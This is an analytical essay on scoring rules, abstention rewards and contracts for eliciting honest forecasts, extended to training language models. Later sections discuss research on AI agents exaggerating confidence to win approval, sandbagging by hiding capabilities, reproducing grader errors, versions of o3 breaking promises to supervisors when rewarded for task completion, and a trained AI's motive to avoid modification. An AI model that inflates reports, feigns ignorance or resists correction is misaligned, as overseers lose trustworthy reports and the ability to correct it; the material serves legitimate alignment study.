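Suppose one adviser knows the chance of an eruption to within 5 percentage points and another knows it to within 6. Each minimizes its worst-case loss by stating the middle of its range. Against a rival who states the exact chance, the first adviser can then lose at most 0.05² = 0.0025 and the second at most 0.06² = 0.0036. A bonus of 0.003 exceeds the first loss but not the second, so the first adviser accepts and the second refuses.

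The margins are very small. If one point is worth $1,000, the first adviser is sure of an expected gain of 50 cents, and the second refuses because accepting would mean an expected loss of 60 cents. The principal also has to know both levels of precision, though not which adviser has which. With a bonus of 0.004 both advisers would accept, and with 0.002 neither would.

The same calculation shows a weakness in the main result, which assumes that an expert's probability is the true one and that nobody can know better. Suppose an expert has good reason to say 50%, but a rival with a newer instrument might know whether the chance is really 10% or 90%. The expert is then in the same position as the pretender in the table and, if equally cautious, also refuses the contract. The contract selects whoever is best informed, so it can turn away people whose advice would still have been useful.

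### When the pretenders agree

The contract also fails when two pretenders make the same forecast. Their errors cancel, and each collects the bonus whether or not the volcano erupts. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge this and say the advisers must be uncertain about each other's knowledge and strategy. Two consultants could arrange to say 50%. They might also both say it independently, if they had read the same guidebook or thought 50% was the natural answer when they didn't know.

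The contract does not deter a pretender who expects the rival to give the same forecast. The paper presents its result as settling the debate over screening experts, which seems too strong because the least informed forecasts are also likely to be the most alike. The principal cannot identify pretenders from matching forecasts, since two experts who both knew the true probability would also match.

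### What the principal has to know

To use restricted beliefs, the principal must know every probability that an expert might reasonably give and how likely each one is. If the principal's list of beliefs leaves out one close to the average, the experts who hold it will decline the contract. The principal may never find out, because these experts look just like pretenders who declined.

To use the contract that relies on research, the principal can know less about what experts believe but must know more about what they can do, including the least that research helps and the most it costs. If the survey in the example cost 2 instead of 1, an expert at 50% would expect to lose 0.5 and would refuse the contract, as the pretender does. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that no single contract works for every possible cost, because any fixed contract limits how much an expert can gain from research, and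 the cost might exceed that limit.

A principal with rival advisers needs to know very little about volcanoes, but it must know that the advisers formed their forecasts separately and that each takes seriously the possibility that the other is an expert.

Competition can also make up for not knowing the cost of research. Braverman and Oshri (2014), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, consider several experts who start from the same public estimate and can improve it at costs the principal doesn't know. They combine a scoring rule with an auction, so that the best expert wins the contract and has a reason to be honest. On average, the principal does as well as if it employed the second-best expert itself.

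## Advisers who want to look competent or to have their advice followed

So far, the adviser has cared only about what the contract pays, but real advisers often want other things too. A consultant wants the client to hire them again, and a manager asked to forecast a product's sales may want the company to launch it. Either motive can lead an adviser to hide its ignorance, even under a contract that would otherwise reward abstention.

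### Experts with a reputation to protect

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models a regulator who must decide how strictly to limit emissions of a chemical. The regulator asks an expert whether the chemical is harmful. Only competent experts can read the scientific literature. The literature may not settle the matter, in which case the question is unanswerable.

A competent expert learns the truth if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that nobody knows. An incompetent expert learns nothing, not even whether the question is answerable. The expert then answers "harmful", "harmless" or "I don't know". The regulator sets the limit, may check something later, and forms an opinion of the expert. In the simplest version, experts care only about how likely the regulator then thinks they are to be competent.

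Suppose that 60 of 100 experts are competent, 30% of questions are answerable, and the chemical is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. On average, 18 of the 100 experts know the answer. The other 82 don't, including 42 competent experts facing an unanswerable question.

In an honest equilibrium, the 18 give the answer, the 82 say "I don't know", and nobody can gain by doing otherwise. The regulator would then think that anyone who said "I don't know" had a 42/82 (0.51) chance of being competent, and that anyone who gave an answer was certain to be competent. If the regulator never checks anything, all 82 would therefore rather guess, so there can't be an honest equilibrium.

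### Checking whether the prediction came true

Now suppose the regulator eventually learns whether the chemical is harmful. The risk of being proved wrong still doesn't deter guessing, because a wrong answer shows only that the expert didn't know, and saying "I don't know" reveals that too.

The 42 competent experts who don't know the answer are as likely to guess it correctly as the 40 incompetent ones and have the same reason to guess, so Backus and Little assume that both groups guess equally often. After a wrong answer, the regulator therefore thinks the expert has a 0.51 chance of being competent, the same as after "I don't know". If everyone else is honest, an expert who guesses right earns a reputation of 1, so guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.76 on average.

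In terms of the abstention contract, the error penalty L is zero, because the expert loses no more by answering wrongly than by admitting ignorance. A principal who writes a contract can set L as high as it likes, but a regulator who only forms an opinion can't think worse of an expert than the evidence justifies.

Once all 82 guess, 59 experts in 100 answer correctly, although only 18 of them know the answer. Of those 59, 39 are competent, so a right answer now earns a reputation of 0.66. That is still better than 0.51, so nobody goes back to saying "I don't know".

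The result depends on how the regulator interprets a wrong answer that nobody was expected to give. If the regulator took any error as proof of incompetence, a guess would be worth 0.5 to the expert and "I don't know" 0.51, so the expert would narrowly prefer to admit ignorance. Backus and Little (2018) discuss such cases in the working-paper version of *I Don't Know* but reject them as fragile, because the regulator would have to believe that incompetent experts guess more often than competent ones with the same incentives. This objection is good if the regulator reasons carefully, but a firm that dismissed every expert after a wrong prediction, without asking why it was wrong, might get more honest answers than one that judged errors fairly.

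Experts who also care about the quality of the decision have a reason to admit ignorance, because the regulator does better by choosing a moderate limit than by acting on a guess. In the example, though, this reason is enough only if experts give the quality of the decision (on a scale from 0 to 1) about as much weight as their reputation when the regulator checks outcomes, and nearly twice as much when it checks nothing.

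### Checking whether anyone could have known

Competent experts can't guess the answer to an unanswerable question any better than incompetent ones, but they do know that it is unanswerable. Backus and Little's solution is for the regulator to check that as well. Suppose it later learns both whether the chemical is harmful and whether the literature could have settled the question. If all the other experts are honest, an uninformed expert can expect the following reputation:

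| Expert | Says "I don't know" | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, question unanswerable | 0.60 | 0 |
| Incompetent | 0.42 | 0.15 |

If the question turns out to be unanswerable, "I don't know" was the only honest reply for any expert, so the regulator learns nothing from it and still thinks the expert has a 60% chance of being competent. If the question was answerable, a competent expert would have known the answer, so "I don't know" earns 0. An incompetent expert can't tell which case applies, so the expected payoff from saying "I don't know" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

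An expert who answers an unanswerable question also earns 0, even if the answer happens to be right. The regulator can reasonably think so badly of such an expert because competent and incompetent experts no longer have the same incentives. A competent expert knows that the check would expose a guess, while an incompetent one might hope to get away with it. An incompetent expert's guess succeeds only if the question is answerable and the guess is right, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

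Let g be the share of experts who are competent, e the share of questions that are answerable, and h the chance that the likelier answer is right. Honesty is an equilibrium when

e ≤ g/(g + h).

In the example, this means that up to about 55% of questions can be answerable.

Checking only whether the question is answerable can also be enough, provided that experts care at least slightly about the decision, since otherwise those who know the answer have no reason to reveal it. Because nobody checks whether a guess was right, the condition becomes e ≤ g/(1 + g), or e ≤ 37.5% in the example.

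Above that limit, some incompetent experts start to guess. If half of all questions are answerable, half of the incompetent experts guess. If 62.5% or more are answerable, all of them do, so anyone who still says "I don't know" must be competent.

Making more questions answerable can lead to worse decisions, because the regulator gets more answers but can trust each of them less. As the share of answerable questions rises from 37.5% to 50%, the average quality of the regulator's decision falls from 0.806 to 0.795, where 1 is perfect.

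Backus and Little suggest several ways to check whether a question can be answered. A second expert could review the quality of the evidence without attempting the question, much as referees for economics journals ask whether the data could have identified the effect. Sometimes the outcome shows that a question was unanswerable, as when an election is so close that nobody could have predicted the winner. In the working paper, they also argue that firms should have experts manage other experts, because an expert manager can tell when a question has no answer.

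### Ratings, leaderboards and unanswerable questions

Backus and Little's model of people also applies to developers who want their language models to look good. A user who rates a reply without checking it is like the regulator who checks nothing. A leaderboard that compares answers with a key is like the regulator who checks outcomes, and most of the influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed give no credit for abstaining. Backus and Little's model suggests that catching errors won't necessarily remove the incentive to guess, because a user who finds that a chatbot gave a wrong answer may reasonably suspect that a better chatbot wouldn't have had the answer either.

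A test that includes unanswerable questions adds the missing check, but only if a model can't distinguish them from the other questions by their wording. Otherwise, a developer can train the model to abstain on the unanswerable questions and guess on all the others. In the example, incompetent experts admit ignorance because any question might be unanswerable.

The test may also need many unanswerable questions. If the questions are yes-or-no and the graders check only whether each question is answerable, the formula never allows more than half of them to be answerable. If the graders also check the answers, the limit is two thirds. A test with open questions needs far fewer unanswerable ones, because a guess is less likely to be right. If a guess at a birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right and g is 0.6, the formula allows about 99.5% of the questions to be answerable.

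The analogy is weakest where the model assumes that a competent expert knows the answer to every answerable question. Under that assumption, saying "I don't know" to an answerable question proves incompetence. But even the best language models lack many recorded facts, such as the date of a minor treaty, and developers want them to admit it. A test with unanswerable questions can penalise a language model for bluffing when nobody could know the answer. Those questions give it little reason to admit ignorance of something a rival might know, so the test must also penalise wrong answers to answerable questions.

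### When a confident report wins approval

An adviser may also have a stake in what the principal does with its advice. Suppose a coding agent must state how confident it is that a change to a program will work, and the principal uses this number to decide whether to allow the change. If the agent's reward is higher when it gets approval, it has a reason to exaggerate its confidence, even if a proper scoring rule also rewards honesty.

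Let p be the true chance of success and r the confidence the agent reports. The agent receives a quadratic score with weight w_C, and approval is worth w_A to it. Suppose first that the principal approves with a probability equal to r. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on r, the agent's expected payoff is

−w_C(r − p)² + w_A r.

The slope of this expression is −2w_C(r − p) + w_A, which is zero at

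r = p + w_A/(2w_C).

If w_C is 1 and w_A is 0.04, the agent adds 0.02 to every report. A principal who knows both weights can subtract the 0.02 to recover p, except when p is above 0.98, because all such agents report 1.

A cut-off distorts reports more. Suppose the principal approves whenever the agent reports at least 0.8, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent. If the agent's true probability p is below 0.8, reporting 0.8 instead lowers its expected score by (0.8 − p)². The agent therefore gains by exaggerating when p is between 0.6 and 0.8.

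| True chance p | Score lost by reporting 0.8 | Gain from approval | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.85 | – | None (already approved) | 0.85 |

Every agent with p between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8. The principal can't recover the true values by subtraction, because the reports are all the same. If those agents' true chances are spread evenly over the range, their changes will work only about 70% of the time.

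Giving the score more weight narrows the range in which agents exaggerate but never eliminates it. With a weight of 4, agents exaggerate from 0.7 up to the cut-off, and with a weight of 100, from 0.78. Just below the cut-off, the squared penalty is close to zero, but the gain from approval is still 0.04.

The principal could instead raise the cut-off to allow for exaggeration. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best cut-off is the lowest acceptable chance of success plus the square root of w_A/w_C. In the example this is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Agents with p of at least 0.8 then report complete certainty, and the rest tell the truth. The principal approves exactly the right changes but learns nothing more about how likely each approved change is to work. If approval were worth 0.09, even a cut-off of 1 would let through agents with p as low as 0.7.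 The method also requires that the principal know both weights and that approval be worth the same on every task.

Catching exaggeration by comparing reports with results takes a lot of data. Lovén and colleagues use a bound under which about 600 checked results are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points, with a 5% chance of each kind of error. For an exaggeration of one percentage point, the bound gives about 60,000.

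### Helpful, honest and independent

Lovén and colleagues build their trilemma on this incentive. An agent chooses an action and reports how likely it is to succeed, which only the agent knows. A strictly proper score rewards honest reports, and the principal approves actions according to the reported confidence. On some tasks, the most useful action has a true chance of success below the level the principal requires. The theorem states that the agent cannot do all of the following on every task:

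- choose the most useful action
- report its true chance of success
- act without the principal turning it down.

The proof is short. On the difficult tasks, an honest report about the most useful action falls below the cut-off, so the principal doesn't approve it. An agent can achieve any two of the aims by giving up the third. It can be honest and accept refusals, exaggerate and always get approval, or choose a safer, less useful action that it can honestly recommend. (The last option requires a safe enough action to exist.)

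The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, and the cut-off is meant to rule out risky actions. The more worrying result is that the reward encourages the agent to exaggerate. Lovén and colleagues argue that better training data won't fix this while raters favour confident answers. They cite a 2026 study of 3,075 people in which a majority came to prefer flattering AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

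The theorem also needs a strict definition of honesty, in which each report must match the chance of success on that task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 70% chance of success and half have a 95% chance. If the agent reports 82.5% every time, it succeeds as often as it claims, and every report clears a cut-off of 80%. The reports would pass ordinary calibration tests but would be useless for deciding which tasks to approve.

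Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks, using Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. For each task, the model produced up to 32 answers, and a program selected the answer with the highest combined payoff from a quadratic score and a bonus for clearing a cut-off. They varied the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the cut-off and the random seed across 540 configurations.

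Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers instead of taking a single one halved the average squared error of the confidence reports. The largest bonus made the error 41% higher than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a cut-off of 0.7, about 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the program had only one answer. Two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi, gave similar results.

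The experiment shows that the formula's predictions hold for real model outputs, but not that a model learns to exaggerate, because nobody trained the models on the payoff. The program knew which answers were right and picked whatever the formula favoured. It measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer. An earlier run asked the models to state their confidence in words, but the researchers abandoned that method because 93% of the selected answers had a stated confidence of 100% and the rest had 95%.

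The bonuses were also large. Even the smallest, a quarter of the weight on the score, made exaggeration worthwhile for an agent up to 0.5 below the cut-off. A smaller bonus might not have the same effect in training. With a sharp cut-off, a model that only tries reports close to the truth may never try one high enough to win approval.

### Cancelling the adviser's stake

If the principal knows what approval is worth to the adviser, it can deduct that amount from the adviser's payment whenever it approves. In the example, it pays the quadratic score minus 0.04 when it approves. The adviser then gains nothing from approval itself, so it again does best by reporting honestly.

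Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal must equal a proper score minus the adviser's own benefit from the decision. In one of his examples, a company's strategy chief asks a division head to forecast demand for a product before deciding whether to fund its development. The division head gains influence if the project goes ahead.

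The simplest version pays advisers whatever they give up by being honest. If the project is worth $50,000 to the division head and an honest forecast leads the company to cancel it, the company pays the division head $50,000. Boutilier notes that this is more generous than necessary. It also leaves the division head equally well off whatever they forecast, so the company has to add a strictly proper score to give them a reason to be honest.

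The principal must know the adviser's stake accurately. If it deducts 0.03 when approval is worth 0.04, the remaining 0.01 still leads every adviser between 0.7 and 0.8 to report 0.8, so an error of a quarter in the deduction leaves half of the original range of misreporting. If the principal deducts 0.05, advisers between 0.8 and 0.9 will report just under 0.8 to avoid approval. Boutilier shows that a score can limit the damage by punishing misstatements most heavily near the cut-off, where they change the decision.

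### Random decisions and separate reporters

A related problem is that the principal can't score a forecast about a project it has rejected. Randomising the decision solves this. Lovén and colleagues summarise a 2014 result by Chen and co-authors, who showed that honesty is optimal if the principal gives every option some chance of being chosen and scales up the score in inverse proportion to that chance. For example, the principal might go ahead with one in twenty of the projects it would otherwise reject, chosen at random, and multiply the adviser's score by 20 on those. On average, the adviser's pay is then the same as if the principal tested every project.

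Randomising means the principal must sometimes knowingly choose the worse option, which may be acceptable for an advertising campaign but not for a drug dose. It also does little to stop an adviser who wants approval for its own sake from exaggerating. Suppose the principal approves 95% of reports at or above 0.8 and 5% of those below. Clearing the cut-off is then worth 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 instead of 0.04, and advisers start exaggerating when their true estimate is about 0.61 instead of 0.6.

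Another remedy is to have one model act and a second model report the chance of success. The reporter earns only the proper score, so it gains nothing from approval and has no reason to exaggerate. Lovén and colleagues prove that this works if the reporter knows as much about the actor's chances as the actor does. This condition is demanding, since the principal needed a report because only the actor had that knowledge.

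Small errors by the reporter affect approvals more than its own score. If its typical error doubles, the loss in its score roughly quadruples but stays small, while the number of tasks it wrongly lets through roughly doubles. The principal also loses the value of every task it turns down, unless it can pass the task to a person or a better model. Lovén and colleagues leave the practical design of such a system to future work.

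### Occasional audits

A principal may not have the resources to check every report. If it checks a random tenth of them and multiplies the scores on those by ten, the adviser's average pay stays the same. Random audits reduce the checking that a proper score requires, but they don't remove any stake the adviser has in the decision, so the principal still has to offset that stake separately.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined audits with compensation and tested the combination on language models. On each of 200 web-search queries, six agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models competed for two places, which went to the agents reporting the highest confidence. The researchers recorded each agent's initial confidence, explained how its payoff would depend on the confidence it reported, and then asked again.

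In some versions, a tool also showed each agent the expected payoff of every report it could make but did not point out the best one. The table shows how far the new reports were from the initial ones and how many of the eligible agents exaggerated enough to cross the cut-off for selection.

| What the agent was paid for | Payoff tool | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cut-off |
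|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (asked again neutrally) | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and a proper score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection and a proper score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Proper score, with selection offset | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| The same, plus a charge for displacing others | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

A proper score alone reduced exaggeration, but about half of the eligible agents still crossed the cut-off. With the tool, even more crossed it, presumably because they could see that exaggerating benefited them. Offsetting the benefit of selection almost eliminated the problem. The final version also credits a selected agent with the value of its contribution and deducts what the others lose when it takes a place. This makes agents lose more when their reports change the selection. Under this version, the agents' reports were slightly further from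 their initial confidence but slightly closer to the actual results.

The agents had the payoff tool whenever compensation was in place, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have worked out for themselves that honesty would give them a higher payoff. Their initial confidence may also have been wrong, in which case an honest agent would still have misled the principal.

Sparse audits make the payments much more erratic, and a human adviser might refuse such a gamble. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditing each report with a probability of 10%, instead of auditing every report, multiplied the variance of the payments by 15 on the search queries and by 30 on a set of database faults. In more than half of the rounds, none of the six agents faced an audit.

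The scheme is also sensitive to mistakes about the adviser's stake. In simulations where the principal misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, compensation and a proper score led to exactly the right selection only about 15% of the time. Adding the charge for displacing others raised this to 46.5%. The scheme doesn't cover benefits that the principal doesn't know about, such as a payment from someone whose website the adviser recommends.

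## What carries over from contracts to reward functions

Zhou and colleagues explained the payment rule to their agents before asking for a report, whereas a model in training rarely gets such an explanation. Most terms of contract theory still have a counterpart in training, but several work differently there.

| In a contract for advice | In training | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Reward | Points cost the developer nothing and have no lower limit |
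| Type | What the model knows about the question, summed up by p | It differs from question to question |
| Menu | The kinds of reply that earn different scores | The developer has to define them |
| Accepting the contract | Answering | The model chooses again for each question |
| Refusing the contract | Abstaining | The developer has to supply this option |
| Participation constraint | Answering beats abstaining when p is above t | The model can't refuse to be trained |
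| The adviser's preferences | Whatever behaviour training has made likely | The reward itself changes them |

*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) draws a similar comparison for an organisation choosing a pretrained model. The hidden characteristic, or type, is how well aligned the model is, which is fixed, like a pretender's general ignorance. Abstention needs a narrower type, because the same model may have learned one date but not another.

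### Selection instead of choice

In economic theory, an adviser compares the options and picks the best one, but training can produce the same behaviour without the model comparing anything. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning mathematically and shows that it works much like natural selection. A kind of answer becomes more common if it scores above the average of the model's current answers to the same prompt, and rarer if it scores below.

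Rewards can't make a kind of answer more common if the model never gives it. Rad and colleagues make this point about correct solutions to problems beyond a model's ability, but it applies equally to abstention. A human adviser can always walk away, but a model has to produce some reply, and "I don't know" is only one possibility. If it abstains once in a thousand attempts and training samples eight answers per question, fewer than 1% of questions will yield an abstention to reward. The developer may first have to teach the model to abstain occasionally, with examples or an instruction. The grader must also recognise an abstention and score it differently from an error, which the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise does not do.

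Selection is also limited to behaviour the model can produce. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, and proposes measuring that response instead of assuming it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, nothing inside the model distinguishes the two groups. The reward can then make the model answer more or less often overall, but no penalty can make it abstain on the hard questions alone. With an error penalty of 1, answering everything earns 34 points and abstaining on everything earns 0, so training favours answering everything. With a penalty of 3, answering everything loses 32 points, so training favours abstaining on everything.

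Some models seem to act on what they believe the contract says. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task over honesty, and other copies on documents describing the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents favoured finishing the task, and 9% when they favoured honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

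Early in training, a model mostly doesn't reason about how its answers will be rewarded, but it may do so more later. If it then abstains because it expects a grader to reward abstention, it loses that reason when nobody is grading, whereas a learned habit of abstaining when unsure may persist.

### Free points

Several difficulties in the economics of advice arise because incentives are paid in money. Crowd workers can't pay fines, and a menu that separates types usually costs the principal extra. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that rewards for AI agents can be free and unbounded. A developer can deduct 99 points for an error as easily as one, so limited liability isn't a constraint, but the developer still loses any right answers that the model withholds.

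Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem still applies when rewards are points that cost no money. The principal in their model was already willing to spend heavily and impose fines, and the contract failed because an expert and a pretender could hold the same belief.

In practice, training also limits the effect of a large penalty. A common method samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, therefore makes practically no difference. The credit and penalty versions of the abstention reward become practically equivalent in training, although as job contracts they could attract quite different people.

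Suppose the model gives four replies to a question, of which one is right, one is wrong and two are abstentions. The rescaled rewards are:

| Error penalty L | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |
| 99 | +0.59 | +0.57 | −1.73 |

Raising the penalty from 3 to 99 mostly removes the advantage of a right answer over an abstention, and hardly changes the pressure against a wrong answer. A developer who picks a very large penalty to be safe may therefore teach the model very little about when to answer.

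### Preferences that the reward changes

A contract doesn't change what the adviser wants. If a firm stops paying a consultant to admit ignorance, the consultant may well go back to guessing. AISI notes that, unlike the utility functions of agents in most economic models, an AI system's utility function can change in response to the system's own actions, because developers train on them. Bergemann and colleagues suggest one interpretation in which a model's preferences are whatever training has reinforced.

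This can help the developer, because the reward has to operate only during training. If the habit of abstaining carries over to new questions, the developer doesn't have to keep rewarding it. But behaviour learned from a flawed reward can carry over too. A firm that finds a flaw in a bonus scheme can rewrite the scheme, while a developer has to train the resulting behaviour out of the model. AISI adds that an AI that knows it is being trained may have a motive to avoid being modified, which an adviser in a standard screening model doesn't have.

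### Which kinds of advice a reward can screen

The map suggests that a reward can screen some kinds of advice much better than others. Screening works best for settled facts with an answer key, because they most easily meet Babaioff and colleagues' condition that no informed adviser shares an uninformed one's belief. A wide range of thresholds then separates a model that has information about a treaty's date from one that doesn't.

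The cases divide more cleanly in some subjects than in others. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models under different error penalties and listed the problems on which each model abstained in at least half of 16 attempts. It then checked how a model trained without a penalty, which almost never abstained, did on the same problems.

| Problems | Accuracy of the unpenalised model on all of them | Its accuracy on those declined at L = 1 | Number declined at L = 1 | Number declined at L = 2 |
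|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder maths problems | 88.5% | 33.6% | 154 | 200 |
| Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | 50.1% | 37.6% | 2,020 | 3,448 |

In maths, the declined problems were plainly different from the rest, and moving the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3 added few more. In medicine, the declined questions were only somewhat harder than average, and the same change added more than 1,400. Many medical questions may really have a p in the middle, for example when a half-remembered fact rules out two of the options. The model may also be worse at judging its own medical knowledge. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, but in either case the choice of penalty matters much more in medicine.

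Forecasts are closer to the impossibility result. A developer can grade them, for instance by training on events whose outcomes are already known, but an informed forecaster and an ignorant one may give the same probability. If a model is asked whether a volcano will erupt this year, under a threshold of 0.75, an expert who knows that the chance is 55% should abstain, and so should someone who has never heard of the volcano. Someone with no training in geology can say "no" about a volcano that has been quiet for a thousand years and expect to be right. Abstention then shows how predictable the event is, but very little about how much the adviser knows.

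For forecasts, asking for a probability and rewarding it with a proper scoring rule makes more sense. The score still can't distinguish an expert's 50% from a pretender's, but a user with only one decision to make may not mind.

Judgement calls, such as whether two companies should merge or which of two essays argues better, are harder still. Often no outcome settles the question, and the grader can only give an opinion. Bergemann and colleagues observe that a reward can depend only on what the evaluator can measure. If the grader can't tell good judgement from bad, both receive the same reward, and the grader has no identifiable error to penalise. In a related result for groups of interacting agents, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that some loss can remain under every available contract when a contract can't distinguish situations that call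 for different actions.

### Capability that a model can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues' framework covers an agent that may both be misaligned and hide what it can do. The agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs and the information it will receive before acting. The designer knows none of this for certain. The agent first sends a report, then receives its information and acts, and the reward depends on the report and the action. A score on a capability test also counts as a report if the developer uses it to decide how much freedom to give the model.

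Their central assumption is that an agent can conceal a capability but can't counterfeit one. A strong chess player can lose on purpose, whereas a weak one can't win on purpose. Each type can therefore imitate weaker types but not stronger ones. (In their formal version, "weaker" means having fewer possible actions and less precise information.)

A revelation principle follows from this. For any scheme of tests, conversations and rewards, however elaborate, to which the agent responds as well as it can, there is a simple scheme with the same outcome. In the simple scheme, the agent reports its type, the designer recommends an action, and the agent does best by reporting honestly and following the recommendation. The proof constructs the simple scheme so that it does for the agent whatever an agent of the reported type would have done in the elaborate one. A false report gains nothing, because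 the agent could already have imitated the falsely reported type in the elaborate scheme.

The principle spares the designer from searching through every possible scheme. But the reward has to deter dishonesty and disobedience in combination as well as separately, because an agent might hide a capability and then use it.

The framework becomes very simple when applied to a single factual question, such as someone's birthday. A model that knows the date can claim ignorance, but one that doesn't know it can produce it only by luck. The reward must make answering better than abstaining for the first model, and abstaining better than guessing for the second. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, any score between 1/365 and 1 for abstaining meets both conditions.

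### When a model can fake knowledge

All of this depends on someone checking the answer. A correct date is good evidence of knowledge, but a confident date is no evidence until it is checked, because a model can state a guess just as confidently. Correct answers are also weaker evidence when there are few options. A model guessing at random gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, though it gets ten in a row right less than once in a million attempts.

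Developers can check answers during training because they choose questions whose answers they already know, while users mostly ask because they don't know the answer. So the assumption about capabilities holds during training, when the developer sets the incentives, but often fails when a user relies on the advice.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that learns to label code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's verdicts. The model might learn to label code by whether it is correct, or by what the engineer would conclude. The two rules give the same labels until someone submits code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the second rule would label correct.

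Two theorems apply to agents that do as well as possible on the training objective, even when conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every such agent reproduces the evaluator's verdicts instead of giving its own honest view. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that reproduces the evaluator's verdicts, because feedback on behaviour alone can't rule it out. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the model.

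Their agents always answer, but the same ambiguity affects abstention. A model could earn full marks in training by abstaining when it is unsure of the answer, or by abstaining when the grader would probably mark the answer wrong. These two rules agree as long as the grader has a reliable key. On a question that nobody can check, a model following the second rule has no reason to hold back a plausible guess.

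### Claiming ignorance

The opposite problem is a model that knows the answer but says it doesn't. The assumption that an agent can hide its capabilities allows for this. An answer key isn't enough to fully detect it, because the key shows that an answer exists but not that the model knew it.

The abstention reward does discourage a model from feigning ignorance, but less so when the credit for abstaining is set high to prevent guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0.5, a model that is certain of its answer loses half a point by withholding it. If abstaining earns 0.9, a value chosen to prevent nearly all guessing, the model loses only a tenth of a point, and any other advantage worth more than that would make feigning ignorance the better choice.

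Bergemann and colleagues study capabilities in general and find that a model benefits from hiding them only when weaker performance leads to better treatment, such as looser permissions. In their example, a developer uses a model's test results to limit what it may do. If more capable models are also better aligned, the ideal limits loosen as scores rise, so no model gains by doing badly, and the developer does as well as if it knew each model's capabilities. If more capable models are worse aligned, the developer would like to restrict them more tightly, but they could avoid this by scoring low, so testing achieves no more than setting the same limit for every model.

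Bergemann and colleagues describe a second route, in which repeated selection favours behaviour that escapes correction, whether or not the model plans it or understands why it is favoured. Needless abstention could presumably spread this way if graders treated "I don't know" too leniently.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to lasting relationships, where a report today can change an agent's permissions tomorrow. That gives a model more to gain or lose from hiding what it knows. Tian separates verification, which limits the claims an agent can back up, from monitoring, which gathers evidence about its characteristics and behaviour. An answer key verifies a claim to know something, but a claim of ignorance calls for monitoring, such as checking whether the model uses the same fact correctly in other tasks.

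### A grader that passes wrong answers

Even when an answer key exists, the grader may misapply it. The effect on the abstention threshold follows from a short calculation, which does not come from the papers cited here. Suppose the grader passes every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, at random. A wrong answer then earns 1 point with probability f and loses L points with probability 1 − f. Its average loss is

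k = L(1 − f) − f.

This takes the place of L in the usual formula, so the threshold becomes k/(1 + k). With L = 3:

| Share of wrong answers passed, f | Average loss k | Threshold | Penalty that would restore 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The threshold also equals (t − f)/(1 − f), where t is the developer's intended threshold. Once f reaches t, guessing scores at least as well as abstaining, however little the model knows. A developer who knows f can compensate with a larger penalty, as the last column shows.

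Graders also reject right answers, which pushes the threshold the other way. If they reject a share g of right answers, the threshold is

(t − f)/(1 − f − g).

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports measured error rates for two graders on the same maths problems. A language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A fixed-rule program passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. If the intended threshold is 0.75, the language model's false passes alone would lower it to 0.62, but its false passes and false rejections together raise it to 0.82. The fixed-rule program's false rejections raise it to 0.84.

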